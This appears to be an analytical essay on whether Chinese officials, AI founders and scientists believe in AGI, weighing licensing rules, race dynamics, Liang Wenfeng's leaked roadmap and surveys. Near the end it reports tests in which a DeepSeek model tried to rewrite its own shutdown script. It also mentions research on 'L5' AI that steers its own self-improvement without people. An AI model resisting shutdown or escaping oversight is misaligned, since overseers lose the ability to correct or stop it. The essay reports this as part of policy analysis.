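People can believe in AGI without fearing it, so a lack of fear doesn't imply disbelief. Yann LeCun, a French-American Turing Award winner who used to run AI research at Meta, told a conference in India in February, "We will have superintelligence, no doubt," according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He doesn't think language models will lead to it, and he argues that a machine would want to dominate people only if its builders gave it that desire.

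LeCun doesn't expect superintelligence soon. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when asked when it would arrive, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blames the recent incidents with rogue agents on badly designed test environments. In the equation, his P(A) is high, at least in the long run, but his P(X | A) is close to zero.

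A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun says there is no such thing as AGI, yet accepts that machines will eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. Most people would call that AGI. An analyst who searched his statements for the term could easily conclude that he doesn't believe such machines are possible, and could make the same mistake about Chinese scientists who dislike the term.

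Michael Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at Berkeley and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is unworried about extinction for a different reason. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and he thinks it is harmful for such talk to dominate public debate. If he gives superintelligence almost no chance, he must give extinction by superintelligence almost no chance too. Since LeCun and Jordan are both unworried but hold opposite beliefs about what machines will eventually do, we can't tell which of them a Chinese executive agrees with just from hearing that he isn't worried about extinction.

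### What strict licensing implies

Inferring disbelief from regulation requires a different calculation. Strict rules count as evidence that a government doesn't believe in AGI only if a disbelieving government would be more likely to adopt them than a believing one. Bayes' rule measures how much such evidence should change someone's mind. With B for belief and E for the evidence, it is:

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | not B) × P(not B)]

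The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities for China. Suppose an observer has no idea whether China's leaders believe in AGI and starts with a 50 percent chance that they do. Suppose also that leaders like China's would impose strict licensing 80 percent of the time if they believed in AGI and 90 percent of the time if they didn't, since leaders who expect less from AI lose less by delaying it. After learning about the licensing rules, the observer would put the chance of belief at 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 47 percent, which is barely different from the starting estimate.

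A scientist's signature on a statement about extinction is much stronger evidence of that scientist's own belief in AGI. Most believers never sign one, so suppose that 10 percent of believers do, compared with 0.5 percent of non-believers. An observer who started at 50 percent should then be 95 percent sure that a signatory is a believer. But some scientists may sign out of courtesy. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* suggests that they know the right words to use with Western colleagues. If courtesy raises the figure for non-believers to 3 percent, the observer should be only 77 percent sure. The last column of the table shows the results for a more sceptical observer who started at 20 percent.

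| Evidence (illustrative inputs) | Chance if they believe | Chance if they don't | Belief, starting from 50 percent | Belief, starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government licenses AI strictly | 80 percent | 90 percent | 47 percent | 18 percent |
| A scientist signs | 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 95 percent | 83 percent |
| A scientist signs, and courtesy is common | 10 percent | 3 percent | 77 percent | 45 percent |
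| A scientist doesn't sign | 90 percent | 99.5 percent | 47 percent | 18 percent |

Allowing for signatures given out of courtesy lowers an initially sceptical observer's result from 83 percent to below half. As the last row shows, a missing signature is about as uninformative as a licensing rule, because most believers don't sign. The short lists of Chinese signatories therefore don't show that everyone else disbelieves. An observer also shouldn't count several signatures from one person as separate evidence, because a scientist who signed once out of courtesy would probably do it again.

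Someone could dispute the 80 percent figure for licensing. But for strict licensing to lower the observer's estimate that Chinese leaders believe in AGI from 50 percent to 20 percent, it would have to be four times as likely if they disbelieve as if they believe. If its probability under disbelief stays at 90 percent, its probability under belief would have to be 22.5 percent. Leaders who believed in AGI would then usually choose not to license chatbots strictly, which is very hard to accept given the purpose of the rules.

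Much of China's AI licensing is about censorship. Chatbots can produce text that no editor has approved, so a party that controls newspapers will want to control chatbots whether it expects AGI in five years or never. If anything, leaders who thought AI would soon become far more persuasive would want tighter control. Cybersecurity also gives governments a reason to regulate whether or not they expect AGI, because today's agents can already break into computer systems.

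Leaders may also be cautious because they think the technology is powerful. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that Xi Jinping told officials in January 2026 that AI is as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He also warned that China must not let it "spiral out of control". He may have meant something much milder than a machine takeover, but he was clearly urging caution about a technology he considered important.

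The timing of China's rules also counts against the idea that disbelief in AGI explains them. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes minimal regulation and massive investment from 2017 to early 2020, followed by a crackdown on technology companies that lasted until late 2022. It attributes such swings mainly to the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and to the state of the economy. Regulation was loosest before 2020, when few governments anywhere were thinking about AGI, but it should have been strict then if disbelief in AGI produced strict rules.

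Regulation doesn't show a lack of ambition either, since Beijing also regulates technologies it clearly believes in, such as electric vehicles. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Five-Year Plan, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang observes that regulation features prominently in the chapter on emerging and future industries, including robots, electric vehicles and quantum technology.

Rules about training would be better evidence of belief in AGI than rules about release. If the Chinese government limited how capable a model could become, or required permission before AI systems did research on their successors, censorship would explain little of the motive. A government that thought AGI was a fantasy would seldom impose such rules.

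### Would a government that believed in AGI race?

The best reply is that belief in AGI would overwhelm caution. On this view, if the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, a government that understands this will race whatever the risk, so a government that holds back must not believe in AGI. Americans often reason this way about their own country. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* sets out the premise that the more important someone thinks AI will be, the more they care who gets it first, and then argues that safety rules would make little difference to the race.

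The reply has some support from game theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Their choice depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how bad it would be to lose control, and how certain it is that superintelligence can be built. In the model, certainty encourages racing, and the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are nearly level. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so a Chinese government that was sure superintelligence could be built would feel some of that pressure.

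But Roussel and colleagues also find that pausing can be in both states' interest if they think losing control would be bad enough. A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Let a safe victory be worth 1 and losing control be worth −C. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the figure they use, so a state that is otherwise certain to win can expect 0.85 − 0.15 × C from racing. If both sides pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. Racing is then better only if C is below about 2.3. If two governments believe equally in superintelligence, one that thinks losing control is twice as bad as victory is good will race, while one that thinks it is ten times as bad will prefer a joint pause.

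In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. They also argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because it assumes that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's military, and a system that powerful would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control.

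A race makes sense if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but people can believe in AGI without accepting that. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by building it first. If AI develops as the industrial revolution did, other countries could keep up. Chinese leaders who compare AI to the steam engine, as Xi did, might therefore focus on adoption even if they were convinced that AI would change the world.

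*'Winning' AI Arms Races* questions the value of reaching AGI a year or two before a rival and then standing by while the rival catches up. A country that expects this has less reason to race. But a commenter on *China won't win the AI race* argues that even a gradual economic, military and industrial advantage is a reason to race, and thinks many governments and investors see AI this way. The commenter adds that people who expect to lose control of AGI see racing as competing for "the privilege of killing everyone".

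Carlsmith points out that people have held back from technologies they had strong incentives to pursue. They have avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons, and nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. The governments that went without nuclear weapons did not doubt that the bomb worked. But America and the Soviet Union raced to build them, and the rivalry between America and China looks more like theirs than like the situation of a small country that chose to go without.

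Not racing is therefore evidence that a government doesn't believe AGI is near, and better evidence than licensing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a government would refrain from racing 30 percent of the time if it thought AGI was near and 90 percent if it didn't. An observer who was 50 percent confident that the government thought AGI was near should drop to 25 percent after learning that it wasn't racing. But the evidence that it isn't racing has to come from chips, spending and secrecy, not from rules about releasing chatbots.

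### From scientists to the state

Even a sincere warning is direct evidence only of what the person giving it believes. How much it reveals about China's leaders depends on how closely their beliefs match those of the country's scientists. Suppose a leading scientist is 60 percent likely to believe in AGI if the leaders do and 40 percent likely if they don't, and an observer starts at 50 percent for both. If a signature makes the observer 95 percent sure that the scientist believes in AGI, the estimate for the leaders rises only to 59 percent. If scientists often sign out of courtesy, it rises only to 55 percent. This calculation assumes the signature carries no other evidence about the leaders, such as a sign that they approved it.

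The connection may be loose. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* doubts that a Chinese scientist would press Western proposals for AI limits on a friend in the Politburo while America is trying to cripple China's AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the government backs China's AI safety institute, which Yao and Zeng help lead, mainly to take part in global discussions, so its backing may not reflect official support for their concerns.

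### Rapid adoption and concern about risk

China's leaders could be worried about the risks of AI even though the country is enthusiastic about using it. The AI that China is putting into phones and offices is different from the superintelligence that Zeng fears. The American companies whose leaders warn most loudly about extinction also sell their models as widely as they can.

As Johnson argues, adoption doesn't show that China has given up on AGI either. A 2026 article in The Wire China adds that analysts who took Beijing's focus on deployment to mean that China was "not AGI-pilled" helped create the belief that Chinese labs weren't working at the frontier. According to the article, the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 then came as a shock.

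China's push to adopt AI is slight evidence against some kinds of concern among its leaders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that dependence on AI may leave people with fewer ways to intervene, so leaders who feared a gradual loss of control would have a reason to keep AI out of some decisions. But they would also want the growth and military strength that AI brings. If leaders with that fear would push adoption 80 percent of the time and indifferent leaders 95 percent of the time, seeing the push should lower an observer's estimate that China's leaders are concerned only from 50 percent to 46 percent. How they adopt AI would be better evidence, particularly whether they keep people in charge of power grids, weapons and the training of new models.

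## What Chinese founders and scientists believe about AGI

Many Chinese founders and scientists have said what they expect from AGI, so there is no need to infer their beliefs from how much they fear it. The heads of several leading laboratories expect AGI and want to build it. Many senior scientists also want it, but doubt that language models alone can lead to it.

### Liang Wenfeng's route to AGI

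In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spent nearly four hours talking to potential investors. A transcript leaked in July and went viral on Chinese social media. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

The wording of the leaked transcript may not be exact. Yao Yun explains in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (2026) ("This 42-page PDF really does sound like Liang Wenfeng") that software turned the speech into text, an AI model tidied the result, and the document doesn't show who is speaking. Yao Yun could not find the recording. The substance is better supported. Li and Wen (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss behind closed doors for 3 hours and 44 minutes?") that a firm that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the content. Two months before the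 leak, Bloomberg Law had also reported, from anonymous sources, that Liang had reaffirmed the goal of AGI to investors.

Liang told the meeting that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI. He described progress as a staircase:

1. **Chain of thought.** The model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Liang placed this step in 2025.
2. **Agents.** The model carries out tasks. This was the step for 2026.
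3. **Continual learning.** The model keeps learning after its developers have finished training it.
4. **Self-development.** The model can do everything people can do, including the research needed to build its own next version.
5. **Embodied AI.** Robots do housework and look after the elderly.

Liang called the fourth step a "singularity", but Phoenix Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's financing meeting: the best quotes") reports him saying that it would be a long, gradual change, not the sudden break the word usually suggests. He also described recursive self-improvement, or at least the start of it, when he said that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to speed up DeepSeek's own work, which he considered the fastest way to AGI.

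Founders have good reason to exaggerate when they are raising money, but some of what Liang told investors would have been an odd way to win them over. He said that DeepSeek's products were by-products of its work on AGI, and that discussing a path to profit at any time in the past three years would have been a waste of time. He did reassure them that DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models if the technology stopped improving. He had already told an interviewer in 2024, before DeepSeek became famous abroad, that its destination was AGI.

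He was vaguer about dates. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, Liang answered that it was a problem, not a single technology, and that the whole world was working on it. According to the transcript, he was sure DeepSeek would achieve AGI if its team stayed together. He clearly thinks AGI is possible and worth building, but it is harder to tell how soon he expects it.

Liang also believes in scaling, the finding that models improve with more parameters (learned numbers), data and computing power. He said DeepSeek was nowhere near the limit of scaling because it couldn't afford to look for it. By his estimate, the world's largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. Training a model as large as the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000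 older ones. A founder in his position would spend little by American standards even if he were certain that AGI was coming.

### Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent

Other Chinese companies have similar ambitions. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot AI's stated goal is "AGI and globalization". In January 2026, its founder, Yang Zhilin, defended the pursuit of AGI at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now Z.ai) held in Beijing. According to the summary in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yang said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people can't let fear halt progress. He was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's own model, but he evidently agreed that fear of AGI was not a reason to stop.

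Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, told the same audience that his team was teaching machines to criticise and improve themselves, and that AI might one day be conscious. Zhipu also aims to build a "fully self-training" model. Tang expected 2026 to bring a new method for building AI, perhaps through continual learning or better memory. But he warned that China's open-source successes might be hiding a widening gap with America.

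Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), Alibaba's chief executive, went further than most in a speech at Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and only a beginning, with superintelligence as the eventual goal. According to Qian's summary, Wu argues that existing data, however vast, contains only what people have already expressed, so a model trained only on it will hit a limit. He expects AI to get past that limit and reach superintelligence by collecting new data from the physical world, improving its own training systems and redesigning its own models.

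Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks AI has already begun to improve itself. He said at AGI-Next that Anthropic's Claude had written 95 percent of the code for its own project. He also mentioned Cursor, an American coding company that retrains its models on new user data every few hours. These loops don't look dramatic because each works only in a narrow setting, and he expects "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Yao used to work at OpenAI, and his time there may have shaped his views as much as his work in China has.

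Some Chinese observers would discount much of this. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that most people at companies who talk about AGI have never researched it deeply and use the term to raise money. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, which reports his remarks, adds that companies often have no agreed internal definition of the term, so an executive's statement may be only a personal view. Zhu also has an interest, since his institute offers a rival approach. But Qian also reports that many AI governance researchers in China think DeepSeek, and perhaps now Z.ai, are the only Chinese labs really pursuing AGI.

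Companies' use of AI suggests that those researchers may be setting the bar too high. MiniMax, another model developer, has a reputation among its Chinese peers for caring only about business. In February 2026 it said that AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. Its chief executive, Yan Junjie, has also said that AGI has to handle images and sound as well as text. A company can automate its research to save money, whatever its founder believes. Still, the leaders of Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which are among the strongest developers in China, have said that they are aiming for AGI.

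### Why many scientists doubt language models

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. In a January 2025 study, CSET collected statements by senior Chinese scientists who doubt that this method alone can produce AGI.

Some Chinese scientists think text is a poor substitute for contact with the world. Zhang Ya-Qin says language models can't "truly understand the physical world". Huang Tiejun says these models get their abilities from a fixed set of data, while a machine with senses and a body can gain new abilities by acting and seeing what happens.

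Others object to the design of the networks. Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences point out that developers enlarge artificial networks by adding neurons, layers and connections, whereas the brain has many types of neuron, selective connections and specialised regions. They would like to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard training method, which traces each error back through the network and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. They suggest rules that more closely resemble the way connections in the brain strengthen and weaken. Such rules might also need less computing power.

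Zeng Yi is trying to build general AI from spiking neural networks. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses, as brain cells do, so the timing of a pulse can carry information. He argues that only an AI that mirrors the structure and evolution of the human brain can be truly beneficial to people. This technical opinion also fits his hope that machines could develop empathy of their own.

Zhu is the harshest critic in the study. He likens China's achievements in language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon, because the climber gets higher but will never arrive. He says the models lack causal reasoning and any real cognitive architecture, and that making them bigger won't help.

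Some of these criticisms have held up better than others. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, listed weak logical reasoning among the faults of language models, but by January 2026 Yao Shunyu could say, with a little exaggeration, that people no longer wrote code because AI did it for them. Zheng also mentioned catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material overwrites what it learned before. The professors and the founders largely agree on this point, since catastrophic forgetting is one of the main obstacles to continual learning, which Liang and Tang both treat as a central problem still to solve.

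Chinese founders and scientists disagree more about when AGI will arrive and whether it needs a body. The table's sources are CSET and Qian for the scientists and the leaked transcript for Liang.

| Person | Institution | Route to AGI | When a body is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | Language models, agents, then continual learning | After AI can build its own successor |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | Large models as the core | To understand the physical world |
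| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | A fusion of general and specialised abilities | In the final stage |
| Zhang Bo | Tsinghua | Language models, then agents in virtual worlds, then robots | In the final stage |
| Huang Tiejun | BAAI | Language models, embodied AI and brain-inspired AI combined | As one of the three parts |
| Song-Chun Zhu | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Agents that develop as children do | From the start |

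Zhu's own project is the most thorough version of this. His team created Tong Tong, a simulated child that began in a small room with toys on a table. They then moved it to a larger room, then to a three-bedroom apartment with a simulated family, then to a kindergarten, and finally to a town, where it had to question different characters to solve a problem. Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, which overstates what a system that does simulated chores has achieved.

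CSET's evidence shows that these doubts exist, but not how common they are. Its analysts searched for papers by Chinese researchers that mentioned both AGI and language models, kept 63, and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. A search like this would miss researchers who are satisfied with language models and see no need to defend them. Several of the critics also want to keep language models and add to them. Tang, for example, said that AI had to be "embodied in the world" while his company went on building larger language models.

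None of these critics is rejecting AGI itself, and both Zhu and Zeng are trying to build it by other routes.

### Fast loops and slow loops

Many American researchers expect AI to speed up its own development mainly by writing code and running experiments on computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as a target for AI that can build its successor without help. Qian argues that Chinese researchers usually imagine something slower and more physical. She quotes Zhang Peng of Z.ai, who would first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The machine would work in what Zhang calls a closed loop, predicting what will happen, acting, observing the result and adjusting its own model.

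CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a similar hope among developers in Wuhan. They expect that data from all kinds of human activity, without the falsehoods found on the web, will help AGI emerge, and that the system will then improve with use.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a physical loop would be slower. Suppose the first new generation of a model takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If all the work is done in software, five generations take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months, or a little over 23. In this purest form of an intelligence explosion, the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow.

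Now suppose that robots need nine of the original 12 months to try things in the real world, and that better software can't shorten this part. Only the other three months halve each time. Five generations then take about 51 months, and every later one takes at least nine. A larger fleet of robots might reduce the nine months, which is one reason this route suits a country with China's factories. A software loop also has delays, because training a large model takes time and chips however clever the researcher is.

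Qian suspects that the shortage of chips has shaped what Chinese researchers believe. China is in trouble if coding and computing power decide who reaches AGI first, but it has an advantage if robots and real-world data matter more. She doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, and points out that Americans, who have plenty of chips, also hold the theory that suits them.

The leaked transcript weakens Qian's contrast. She wrote, apparently before the leak, that DeepSeek was focusing on multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text). Liang told investors that DeepSeek would not work on video generation or world models (systems that predict how an environment will respond to an action) because they had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He put robots last, partly because he thought building them first would be exhausting. He plans to automate AI research with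 software, which is close to the American plan. He differs mainly in expecting the change to be gradual, as it probably would be with so few chips.

According to Thompson, some Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could "govern" its own self-improvement without human intervention. The label recalls the scale for self-driving cars, on which a level 5 car never needs a driver. An L5 AI would decide for itself what to change and whether the change had worked. It could easily break the red line against unapproved self-improvement that Zhang Peng and others endorsed in Beijing in 2024. The papers show that the idea has entered Chinese research, though not that anybody can build such a system.

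### AGI without superintelligence

Jacques Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", and several of the founders' remarks support this. At AGI-Next, Tang described "so-called" superintelligence as perhaps exceeding human abilities "in certain areas". Chess programs already do that. He hoped that better memory and continual learning would make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that progress was linear and only felt faster to the people watching it.

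Liang's expectations are also fairly modest for someone who talks about a singularity. He thinks AI might eventually account for 10 percent of the world's GDP, and that it will help with housework after it learns to build its own successors. Ten percent would make AI one of the largest industries in history, but most people who expect superintelligence think it would transform or replace the whole economy. The figure is only a rough guide to what he believes, since a cheap technology can change society without accounting for a large share of GDP.

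Wu is the clearest exception, because he has named superintelligence as the goal. Yao Shunyu said he called autonomous learning the most important part of ASI on the first slide of his Silicon Valley talks in 2022 and 2023. Liang's fourth step is also hard to reconcile with AI that stops at the human level, because if a model can do everything people can and builds a better model, the new model can do more than people can. Repeating this process leads to superintelligence unless something stops it.

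Thibodeau's impression therefore seems about half right. Most of these founders don't plan around superintelligence, and few describe a sudden intelligence explosion. But several expect AI to improve itself past the human level, and they seem to assume this will happen slowly enough for companies and societies to keep up.

That assumption can greatly reduce the fear of extinction without reducing belief in AGI. Let A be the arrival of AGI, S the arrival of superintelligence and X an existential catastrophe. Leaving aside disasters that don't involve AGI:

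P(X) = P(A) × [P(S | A) × P(X | S) + P(not S | A) × P(X | A, not S)]

Suppose two people both put the chance of AGI at 90 percent, and the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if AGI leads to superintelligence and 1 percent if it doesn't. One thinks AGI has an 80 percent chance of leading to superintelligence, and the other thinks the chance is 10 percent. The first should put the overall risk of catastrophe at 7.4 percent and the second at 1.7 percent, more than a fourfold difference even though they are equally confident about AGI.

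The second person still believes in transformative AI. Machines that could do the work of most engineers, doctors and scientists would change society as much as the steam engine did, even if they never became much cleverer than the people they replaced. People who expect slow progress will also give a lower P(X | S), because they think they will have years to notice and fix problems.

Zhang Bo is an exception to this pattern. He expects AGI to arrive in stages, with robots last, but still thinks people will lose control of machines that surpass them. He told AGI-Next that people want AI to take on ever more complex tasks but fear that it may surpass them and become "a new kind of subject". People have time to respond to a slow change, but they could also become dependent on AI as it happens.

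Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek expects superhuman AI but fears concentrated power more than extinction, according to a September 2026 post that Irene Zhang discusses in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, published by ChinaTalk. Antipov (2026), in *Гитлер с атомной бомбой. В DeepSeek так описали монополию на ИИ* ("Hitler with an atomic bomb: how DeepSeek described a monopoly on AI"), reported a comparison from DeepSeek that month that sounds like the same argument. The fear is that whoever controls an obedient AI could rule everyone else. If that rule became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even though humans had never lost control of the AI.

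People who fear a monopoly have a reason to give powerful models away, and DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. Liang told investors that a company that tried to keep all of AI's profits for itself would be "abandoned by history". This belief is convenient for a company that is behind, but he stated it to investors who might have preferred a monopoly.

Open release, the remedy for concentrated power, makes loss of control harder to deal with, since a developer can't recall a downloaded model. DeepSeek now acknowledges this. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models will face stricter review before open release"), describes a policy DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026. The policy lists loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and harmful manipulation,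 and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that about a week before the policy, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without DeepSeek's safeguards and 12 percent with them. Those safeguards run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download a model don't get them. DeepSeek says it will therefore test models without the safeguards before releasing the weights, and will publish models as capable as the world's best only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

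## What surveys of Chinese researchers and students found

The Chinese scientists who warn of extinction are famous and may not represent their colleagues' views. In available surveys, most Chinese researchers and about half of elite students thought AI could match or surpass humans. Their answers about the danger differed widely, and only about a third supported a pause in development. All this evidence is old or comes from unusual groups. There appears to be no representative survey of AI researchers in China from 2025 or 2026.

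### Zeng Yi's survey on strong AI

Zeng Yi, one of the signatories, and his colleague Kang Sun ran the most relevant survey. They put 13 questions online from May 18 to July 14, 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and received 1,032 valid responses. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, published in 2023, defines strong AI as AI that matches or surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence, so the term covers both AGI and superintelligence.

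More than 76 percent of the respondents who worked in AI thought strong AI was achievable, and people in other fields gave similar answers. Of all respondents, 77 percent said people should develop it and 68 percent said it would pose an existential risk. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views. About 69 percent thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans. Zeng himself has similar fears and hopes.

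The respondents included 63 experts with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, such as fellows of the China Computer Federation. They were slightly more likely than other respondents to call strong AI achievable (81 percent) and to see an existential risk (72 percent). The 72 percent is 44 people out of 61, so the small gap between the experts and everyone else could easily be chance. Still, concern doesn't seem to have been confined to people who knew little about the field, although respondents outside AI were more convinced of the risk than those working in it.

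Few of these experts expected rapid progress. Zeng and Sun asked them which animal AI could match by 2030 in adapting to its surroundings. Twenty-one percent chose the fruit fly, 16 percent the rat and 5 percent (about three people) humans. Among all respondents, the most common date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

About 89 percent of respondents chose some date for strong AI, including those who chose "after 2120". Corvino and Li's 2024 article on student opinion misreports this as around 90 percent expecting strong AI only after 2120, which makes the respondents look far more sceptical than they were. Zeng and Sun also use a doubtful comparison to conclude that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than foreign ones. They compare the 89 percent, which is the share of respondents who chose a date, with the year 2109 from a survey by the Australian researcher Toby Walsh.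 But 2109 appears to be when Walsh's typical expert thought human-level AI would be 90 percent likely.

The sample can't show whether the signatories are typical. Zeng and Sun posted an open link and shared it among friends on WeChat, so people who already cared about strong AI were probably more likely to answer. Only 29 percent of respondents were AI scholars or developers. Huang Tiejun, another signatory, helped the team reach scientific organisations, so some respondents may have come through the signatories' networks.

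The wording of the question about existential risk also makes a yes hard to interpret. Respondents could answer yes whether they thought strong AI had a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of destroying humanity. They could also answer yes if they considered strong AI impossible but thought it would be dangerous if it existed.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University from April 18 to 20, 2024. They recruited respondents through "Treehole" online forums, which are open only to a university's current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80).

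| Statement | Agreed | Neutral or unsure | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 percent | 12 percent | 7 percent |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 percent | 9 percent | 6 percent |
| The world should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35 percent | 21 percent | 43 percent |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 percent | 18 percent | 33 percent |
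| AI could threaten the human race | 17 percent | 19 percent | 64 percent |
| AI will develop safely without US-China cooperation | 26 percent | 14 percent | 61 percent |

Half the students expected AI to surpass humans, but only 17 percent agreed that it could threaten humanity. At least a third therefore expected AI to surpass humans without agreeing that it could be a threat. This is direct evidence that elite Chinese students commonly believe in such AI without fearing it. Tsinghua students, who said they were more familiar with AI, were less likely than those at Peking University to expect it to surpass humans.

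Zeng and Huang seem to have been in the minority in supporting a pause. Corvino and Li also cite a Chinese poll by Zeng's Center for Long-term AI, in which 27 percent supported the pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 and another 6 percent wanted to pause all large models. The total of 33 percent is close to the students' 35 percent. In the United States, polls by YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support, though they were taken in 2023, when the pause letter was in the news.

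The students were far less worried than Zeng and Sun's respondents, of whom 68 percent saw an existential risk. This must be partly because Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, while Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, which many of the students didn't expect to surpass humans. But this can't explain the whole gap. If 68 percent of the students who expected AI to surpass humans had also seen a threat, the overall figure would have been at least 34 percent, twice what Corvino and Li found.

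The rest may come from who answered or how the question was worded. Corvino and Li say the question asked how worried the student was that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but they report the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could pose an extinction-level threat. A student who thought extinction possible but wasn't worried about it might have answered either way. Translation may also have affected the results. Corvino and Li found no natural literal translation of "transformative AI", so they used 前沿人工智能 ("frontier AI"), which describes how advanced a system is rather than how much it changes society.

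Students may also have given answers they thought acceptable. The survey was anonymous, but they had to supply a WeChat ID to get paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities could have influenced them. The questions about regulation and cooperation with America were the most political, and most students' answers to them matched government policy. But 82 percent of Americans in a 2022 poll also wanted AI regulated, so the Chinese students' support for regulation doesn't need a special explanation. The students also chose surveillance and loss of privacy as the most concerning risk from AI, an unlikely answer from people trying to please the Chinese state.

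### Last among the causes of extinction

When Corvino and Li asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) last, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

This is good evidence that most of these students don't think the problem is as urgent as Zeng does, but poor evidence that they doubt AGI, because a ranking shows only the order of the risks, not their size. Suppose one student puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 10 percent and the risk from AGI at 5 percent, with the other causes in between. A second student thinks AGI is impossible and gives AI no chance of causing extinction. Both would rank AI last, and so might a third student who is certain that AGI is coming but expects it to be safe.

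American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking doesn't distinguish China from the United States. The students' answers also depended a lot on the options they were given. When Corvino and Li asked them which risk from AI concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, behind surveillance.

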